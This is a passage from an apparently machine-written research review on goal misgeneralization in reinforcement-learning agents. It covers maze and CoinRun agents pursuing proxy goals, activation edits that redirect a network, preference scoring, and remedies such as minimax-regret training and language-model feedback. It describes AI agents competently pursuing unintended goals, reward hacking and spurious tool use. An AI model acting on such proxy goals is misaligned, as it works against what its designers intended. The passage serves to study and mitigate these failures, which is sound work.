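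In one test, the researchers raised just one of a layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel. The network often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation and ignored the cheese. It still found its way through the corridors, which suggests that the edit changed its destination but not its ability to navigate. This is the best evidence so far that a network's internal workings, and not only its behaviour, can combine a wrong goal with intact skills.

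Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the network went. The network was much harder to steer to some places than to others, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's values with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The network pursued cheese much less. Mini and colleagues report that this often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the network seek cheese any more than before, although it should have had some effect if the edit changed the strength of a desire. The results therefore fit a change in perception at least as well as a change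 in desire.

### One score for each object

The other test of a goal is whether an agent's choices are consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tested this with many agents and many pairs of objects. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes. The 12 possible training objects combined three colours with four shapes.

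The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, either red or black, which gave 96 more agents and a total of 108. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a worthless second object, called a distractor.

Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which makes 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

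To measure consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The chance that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If a cross scores 400, a ring 200 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 76% of the time, the ring over the diamond 76% of the time, and the cross over the diamond 91% of the time. If the agent kept the first two preferences but preferred the diamond to the cross, no set of scores could describe its choices well.

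Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, and excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. This is a real finding about the agents, because nothing in training had required them to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

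Goal misgeneralization requires intact skills as well as consistent preferences, and the agents' consistent preferences do not show that they were competent. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object at zero, and on average objects scored below that. An agent that reaches neither object in 200 steps in such a small maze is hardly pursuing either one skilfully. The scores also do not measure how directly an agent went to the object it reached.

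### What training leaves behind

The researchers averaged each agent's scores over all objects that shared a feature. Agents trained on one object usually followed its shape more than its colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

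Earlier targets still influenced agents after further training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened its learning of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

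Brown and Young's method for predicting such preferences, called latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of each network with ten numbers. It imitates training by adjusting these numbers so that a simple model of the agent becomes more likely to reach its target. Write φ for the list of features an object has, w for the ten numbers, and S for a table that determines how easily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one affects another. The object's value v and the probability of reaching it when it is the only object are

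v = φ · Sw

P(reach the object) = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The method also includes a parameter τ, which stops the model from becoming certain to reach its target. If all ten numbers start at zero, training continues until the target's value is 1/τ. Any other object, with features φ′, then has the value

v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the target. The table shows this formula's results for two training targets, using the τ and S values that Brown and Young fitted to their agents.

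| Object in the test | Value after training on a red cross | Value after training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The training target | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| A green object with the target's shape | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| A red ring | 0.35 | 0.68 |

After training on the red cross, the model favours the object with the right shape. After training on the red diamond, it favours the one with the right colour, as the real agent did.

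The formula also helps explain the effects of a second stage of training. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. Further training on the red cross has to add only 0.83 to reach 1.43, so it changes the agent less and leaves the cross shape with a lower value. Old preferences persist because the second stage stops once the new target is valuable enough, and nothing in it requires removing the value of blue or of diamonds.

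A single set of 57 fitted parameters covers all 298 agents. The method's error, measured as the average divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices, was 0.151, where zero would be perfect. Predicting that every outcome was equally likely gave an error of 0.368. A version using only the last stage of training did worse than the full method, at 0.204, so earlier stages matter. A version with both stages modeled as simultaneous was almost as good, at 0.153, so the order of the stages explains little of the overall variation.

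### Why shape won this time

Brown and Young attribute the agents' strong preference for shape to their convolutional networks, because earlier research had found that such networks classify pictures more by shape than by colour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2022 agents also had convolutional networks and usually followed colour.

Visibility probably accounts for part of the difference. In the 2022 mazes, an object might cover a single pixel, which has a colour but no shape, and the red line was often missing. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object had its own square of 16 by 16 pixels. But agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes could also see both objects clearly, and most still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

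The colours also differed. Yellow uses two colour channels, red and green, so an agent that learns to look at only one of them can still see a yellow gem but may miss a red line. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each used one channel, and none of their training targets was yellow. Shape matters too. A cross outweighed red but a diamond did not, so shape might or might not outweigh colour when the objects are a line and a gem.

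No study has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that a new seed can reverse a preference. This problem affects averages over many agents less than results from a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond. In any case, neither "agents prefer colour" nor "agents prefer shape" holds as a general rule.

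### What the agent and device comparison can establish

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires comparing agent and device descriptions. This comparison can show that a path was directed at something, but not, by itself, which feature made that thing the target.

Suppose an agent walks directly to a yellow gem in a maze that also contains a red line. Let R₁ be a reward for reaching yellow objects and R₂ a reward for reaching anything visible in the green channel. For a path τ, Bayes' rule gives

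P(R₁ | τ) / P(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)]

where η is the prior weight of each reward. In this maze both rewards are earned only at the gem, so they make the path equally probable and the first fraction is 1. The path leaves the observer's opinion of the two goals exactly where it was. Only a different test, such as one with a green line, can separate them.

The definition also does not require a stable goal. In the gridworld check, the comparison classified paths as an agent's even when the target square changed from one path to the next. A network that goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another could therefore count as an agent in both. This is reasonable for judging whether each path was directed, but it leaves open whether one goal explains all the paths.

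The other definition from 2022 requires the agent's behaviour to be consistent with some unintended goal. The cheese network's behaviour is not consistent with "reach the corner", because the network usually reaches the cheese. It may be consistent with "reach the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise the corner", but almost any behaviour can be made to fit a goal if the observer may add conditions after seeing it. Both definitions therefore need a limit on which goals count, which neither provides.

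In practice, choosing a useful prior over objectives is also generally hard, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. They did the computation only for the gridworld, so nobody has used it to classify the CoinRun or cheese agents. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues had also tested the underlying method only in small gridworlds.

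In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a two-way classification. They measured how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse chooses between two directions, one of which leads to cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

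Their measure depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. In one experiment, they enlarged the rewarded area of a grid. The best policy went to the nearest rewarded squares. As the area grew, the policy's score for the true goal fell, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because its behavior matched the goal of reaching only those nearest squares.

The measure also covers only the conditions in which the researchers observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should still predict behaviour after the change. By that standard, "reach the yellow line" was a spurious goal for many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. A goal defined by a feature, "reach what is visible in the green channel", predicted their behaviour after more of the changes.

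### Whether consistent choices are enough

A network could make perfectly consistent choices by adding a fixed amount for each feature an object has, such as being red or being a cross, and moving towards the object with the larger total. Brown and Young's results suggest that their agents come close to this. Giving each agent a separate score for every object reduced the error from 0.368 to 0.092, while giving it only a value for each colour and shape, and adding them, reduced the error to 0.125. The simple sum therefore achieved about 88% of the improvement that separate scores did, so "feature preferences" describes most of the pattern in their agents' choices.

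Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, even with better measurements, because the result always depends on how they have chosen to model the system. One of their objections is that an observer can describe a goal at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or food in general, and there is always a more specific goal that fits the same behaviour.

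Another of their examples closely resembles the gem experiment. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think the mouse can still be directed towards cheese, because the environment partly determines its goal. If the same applies to the maze agent, it may still have been looking for the yellow line and mistaken the gem for it. It would then have had the right target but relied on the wrong cue to find it. The test mazes contained no yellow line, so they could not show whether the agent would have preferred one.

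Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside networks will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that their classifiers could not identify the task from raw weights. Mini and colleagues tested the question more directly by examining the signals in one working network, and they could change its destination. Their result may not carry over to other networks, however, for the reason Rajcic and Søgaard give.

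The objection about fine-grained descriptions is sound, but it also applies to people and animals, and some attributions of goals are still more useful than others. The objection is strongest against precise claims, such as that an agent wants yellow objects. The broader claim that an agent can still navigate but uses that ability to reach the wrong place requires much less detail about what the agent wants.

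The cheese network supports that broader claim better than the gem experiments do. Its mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and that route may begin by leading away from the destination. An agent that simply moved towards an attractive feature would get stuck in dead ends. The network usually reached its destination, and after the researchers changed one internal number, it often navigated to a different one. Saying that such a network "responds to another feature" describes how it selects a destination but doesn't account for its ability to get there.

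## Whether the distinction changes the remedy

Distinguishing a confused agent from one with the wrong goal matters less if the same remedy fixes both. A sceptic would predict that training on more varied levels does so. Someone who thinks the distinction is real would predict that methods for making agents more capable leave the wrong goal in place, and may make an agent better at pursuing it.

### When better planning makes things worse

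In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo and two co-authors argue for the second prediction. Their example is an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts which state follows an action, and the reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state brings. The agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

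If such an agent fails because it mispredicts the results of its actions, a better transition model will help. But suppose the reward model assigns high reward to the top right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. An agent with a poor transition model will get lost in some mazes and occasionally reach the cheese by accident, whereas one with a perfect transition model will always go straight to the corner and get the cheese only when it lies on the way.

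The argument holds only if the reward model's error is systematic and improving the transition model does not correct it. New training data could easily improve both models. Ngo and his co-authors offer the planner mainly as an aid to intuition, and the CoinRun and maze agents have no separate transition model to improve.

Some recent evidence suggests that agents can become more skilled and more prone to error at the same time. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In some runs, they attached an irrelevant marker to every factual question, such as a line imitating a reference to a web index. They then added the marker to maths problems, and on one set the agent searched needlessly 40.1% of the time with the marker and 0.9%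 without it. When they instead attached programming markers to the maths problems in training, the agent ran hardly any more Python code on ordinary factual questions.

The agent's accuracy on the factual task had risen from about 45% to 75%, but it had made little progress on the maths. Yang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut formed only for the tool the agent had learned to use reliably. The wording of the marker also mattered, since programming markers on factual questions raised pointless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. With only two tasks, some other difference between them could explain the result. Even in the most extreme case, the pointless searches left accuracy almost unchanged, so the agent learned a shortcut for choosing tools but not clearly a wrong goal.

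### Averages and worst cases

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested a remedy much more directly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compared ordinary training with training that concentrates on the levels where an agent falls furthest short. Write R(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ. The policy's regret in that level is the return it loses compared with the best possible policy there:

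Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ R(π′, θ) − R(π, θ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for maximum expected value, which means the policy with the highest average return over a fixed distribution of training levels, Λ_train:

max_π E_θ∼Λ_train [ R(π, θ) ]

The alternative is minimax expected regret. An adversary, which is a program that selects levels, may choose any distribution Λ over the available levels, and the aim is a policy whose regret stays low even under the worst choice:

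min_π max_Λ E_θ∼Λ [ Regret(π, θ) ]

An invented example shows how differently the two objectives treat rare levels. There are 1,000 solvable mazes, and reaching the cheese is worth 1 point. The cheese is in the corner in 990 of them and elsewhere in the other 10.

| Invented results | Policy that finds the cheese | Policy that goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Success with cheese in the corner (990 mazes) | 98% | 99% |
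| Success with cheese elsewhere (10 mazes) | 98% | 0% |
| Average return | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Largest regret in any maze | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The policy that goes to the corner fails completely in ten mazes, but this lowers its average by only about 0.01, and slightly better navigation in the other 990 makes up the loss. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret would choose those ten. Training on them would give the corner policy no reward until it changed.

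### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result about each objective. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return there by more than C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, β is their share in deployment, and ε is how far short of the optimum training may stop.

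For training that maximizes expected value, they proved that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training average, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC of the true return there. Such a policy can act optimally in the non-distinguishing levels, and its mistakes in the distinguishing ones lower its training average by at most α. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.8, training that stops 0.01 short of the optimum could produce an agent that loses more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is, because it leaves out the learning algorithm's biases.

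For minimax expected regret, they proved that every policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever β is. A policy that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε under every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution.

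This guarantee holds only if the developers can train in distinguishing levels, the reward is correct in those levels, and the deployment levels belong to the set the adversary can choose from. The developers don't need to know the proxy. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst distribution, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

The minimax regret guarantee can be much weaker if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can avoid regret in both, and if the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, reducing regret below 0.5 on other levels does not improve the objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) addresses this by repeating the minimax regret optimization on levels the adversary has not yet selected, while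 preserving performance on the earlier ones.

When the reward function itself may be wrong, training has to account for a different kind of worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents against the worst reward function that still correlates with the imperfect one the designers wrote. They studied reward hacking, but the guarantee against goal misgeneralization depends on the assumption they relaxed, that the designers' reward function is correct.

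The minimax regret proof does not use the proxy. It bounds the return an agent loses, whether the agent runs to the wrong place or stands still. The argument about averages also covers both failures, since a policy that froze in the rare levels would likewise lose at most α. In theory, then, both failures come from the same weakness and have the same remedy, which supports the sceptic's view.

### Three maze games

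Abdel Sadek and colleagues used small mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Their ordinary training method was domain randomization, which here means drawing levels from a fixed mixture. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels this method needed before the agents generalized as intended.

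| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish in separate places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these thresholds, the agents kept their skills, still doing well on ordinary levels and at the proxy goal on the distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference, so the amount of variation needed depends on the game.

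The researchers compared this with two methods that prioritize levels where the agent's regret is high. The first is a robust form of level replay from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). It samples levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store. The agent learns only from stored levels. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the agent's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

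Both methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, they prevented the failure when such levels made up only 1% of the mixture, and some versions did so with a smaller share. The most successful combination was ACCEL with the exact best possible return for each level, which the researchers calculated with a path-finding program. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

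The best possible return in a level is rarely known outside small games. The practical alternative was to estimate it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, and these levels seemed to offer little to learn.

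Some agents trained with the regret-based methods also had blind spots, places in a maze where they would not go for the cheese, though they found it nearly everywhere else. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the methods often encountered too few to build a useful store. When the mixture contained none, only one version of ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization, because it could create distinguishing levels itself by moving the cheese or changing the numbers of keys and chests.

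Longer training with domain randomization did not always close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended this training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. The failure gradually disappeared when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower percentages the agents still did worse than most regret-based agents had after 200 million steps. However, the regret-based methods took about twice as long per run because they also had to try out levels to score them.

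The design of Cheese on a Dish made the wrong goal unusually easy to learn, because the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the researchers marked each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. The thresholds therefore depend partly on how easily the network can learn the proxy, a factor that neither theorem includes.

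Choosing hard levels is not enough. When the researchers had the adversary minimize the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret, about 80% of the mazes it stored in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable under most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret is zero on an unsolvable maze, since no policy could do better there.

### Methods built for robustness

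Regret-based training predates the experiments that moved the coin. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED because designing a good range of training environments by hand is slow and error-prone. It trains three networks together:

- The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train.
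- The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels.
- The adversary designs the levels and earns reward when the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly.

The difference between the two agents' returns is an estimate of regret. If quicker solutions earn more, the adversary does best by building the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the levels become harder, which produces a curriculum.

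Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%, while agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. Agents trained against an adversary that simply minimized return solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze.

"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" (2020) also proved that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. An agent that runs past a coin it could reach fails where success is possible, so the 2020 result already rules out that behavior in principle. In the paper's maze experiments, the adversary also chose where to put the goal, so it could easily have exploited a protagonist that had learned to go to a fixed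 place.

Prioritized replay, by contrast, came from an effort to make agents learn faster and score higher on new Procgen levels (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020, *Prioritized Level Replay*). The program scores each level by how far off the agent's reward predictions were in its latest attempt. The agent then returns more often to levels with high scores and to levels it has not played for a long time. Test returns improved significantly in 10 of the 16 games. When prioritized replay was combined with a method that alters the images, the average gain over ordinary training was 76%.

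Jiang, Dennis and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2021 by replacing prediction errors with estimates of regret. They also stopped training the agent on newly sampled levels, which they used only to decide what to store. They proved that this version yields a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, though training may never reach one. At an equilibrium, neither the agent nor the program choosing levels can gain by changing its strategy alone.

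This history mostly supports the sceptic. Researchers built the remedy to make agents robust and to give them a curriculum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied it to goal misgeneralization with little change. If goal misgeneralization needed a fundamentally different treatment, the remedy should have worked less well.

PAIRED did not come entirely from outside AI safety, though. Its authors include Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helped fund it. The paper presents environment design partly as a way to find situations in which a system would act unexpectedly. Michael Dennis, its joint first author, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

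The first use of level replay supports the other side. In the 2020 Procgen experiments, it raised the average CoinRun score from 8.6 to 8.8. The coin was always at the far right, so training would not correct an agent that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Better running and jumping would raise that agent's score without changing its wrong goal, as the second prediction says. Regularization has the same limitation.

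More varied training fixes a wrong goal only if it includes situations where pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy require different behaviour. Capability failures also need the right kind of variety, since varying the coin's position would not help an agent that freezes when the colours change. The distinction still helps a designer decide what to vary. A low score shows that something is wrong, but seeing an agent run competently past the coin suggests varying the coin's position.

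### Adding information about the goal

Other methods supply information about what the designer wanted. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) started with an agent trained on ordinary *CoinRun* levels, with the coin at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. A program called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

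A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the coin hypothesis, which the agent then used as its reward for another 100,000 training steps. A separate "prudent" agent had no human help and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. The agents were tested on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
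| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% |
| Agent with the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The choice between two images conveys one bit of information, and 100,000 steps is 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training. This was enough to change the agent's target, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues do not say how many of those failures were deaths. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it generates its hypotheses or whether it would find the right pair in a more complicated case.

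Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model instead of a person. They trained an agent in Procgen mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner, and paused after two thirds of training. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and some of the agent's paths, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

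Following its suggestion, the researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and grouped the resulting paths into 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 judged which path in each pair was better, and the researchers trained a reward model on its answers. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with this reward. In 77% of cases, GPT-4 could tell whether a path reached the cheese, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

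The agent did better on the test mazes for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear during training. It did no better when the region was a single square because, Nait El Barj and Sautory explain, the goal and the proxy are then indistinguishable. Even a perfect reward would not help in that case, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same thing in every training maze.

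Yang and colleagues used a similar remedy for pointless searches. A small language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. In the case where the marker had triggered searches on 40.1% of problems, the rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

Ordinary generalization methods need only levels and a reward. The table lists what the remedies need beyond that.

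| Remedy | What else it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More random variation | Enough levels that separate goal from proxy | Someone must know what to vary |
| Minimax regret | A way to find or make such levels, and an estimate of the best possible return in each | Poor estimates can make it worse than ordinary training |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Unrewarded experience of the new setting, and a person's choice between hypotheses | The right hypothesis must be among those offered |
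| Nait El Barj and Sautory | A description of the goal in words, a language model, and paths from altered levels | No gain if the agent's own training levels never separate goal from proxy |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model's judgement of each use of a tool | The judge must know when a tool is necessary |

Armstrong and colleagues collected experience in the new setting, as did Nait El Barj and Sautory, so their methods fall outside the strict definition of zero-shot generalization.

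The two failures should respond most differently to information about the goal. Choosing the picture of the coin can redirect an agent that runs and jumps well. It would not help an agent that freezes when the colours change, because that agent can no longer act on any goal. The frozen agent needs practice with other colours, which would not stop the first agent from running past the coin. This is a prediction, since none of these studies gave both treatments to both kinds of agent.
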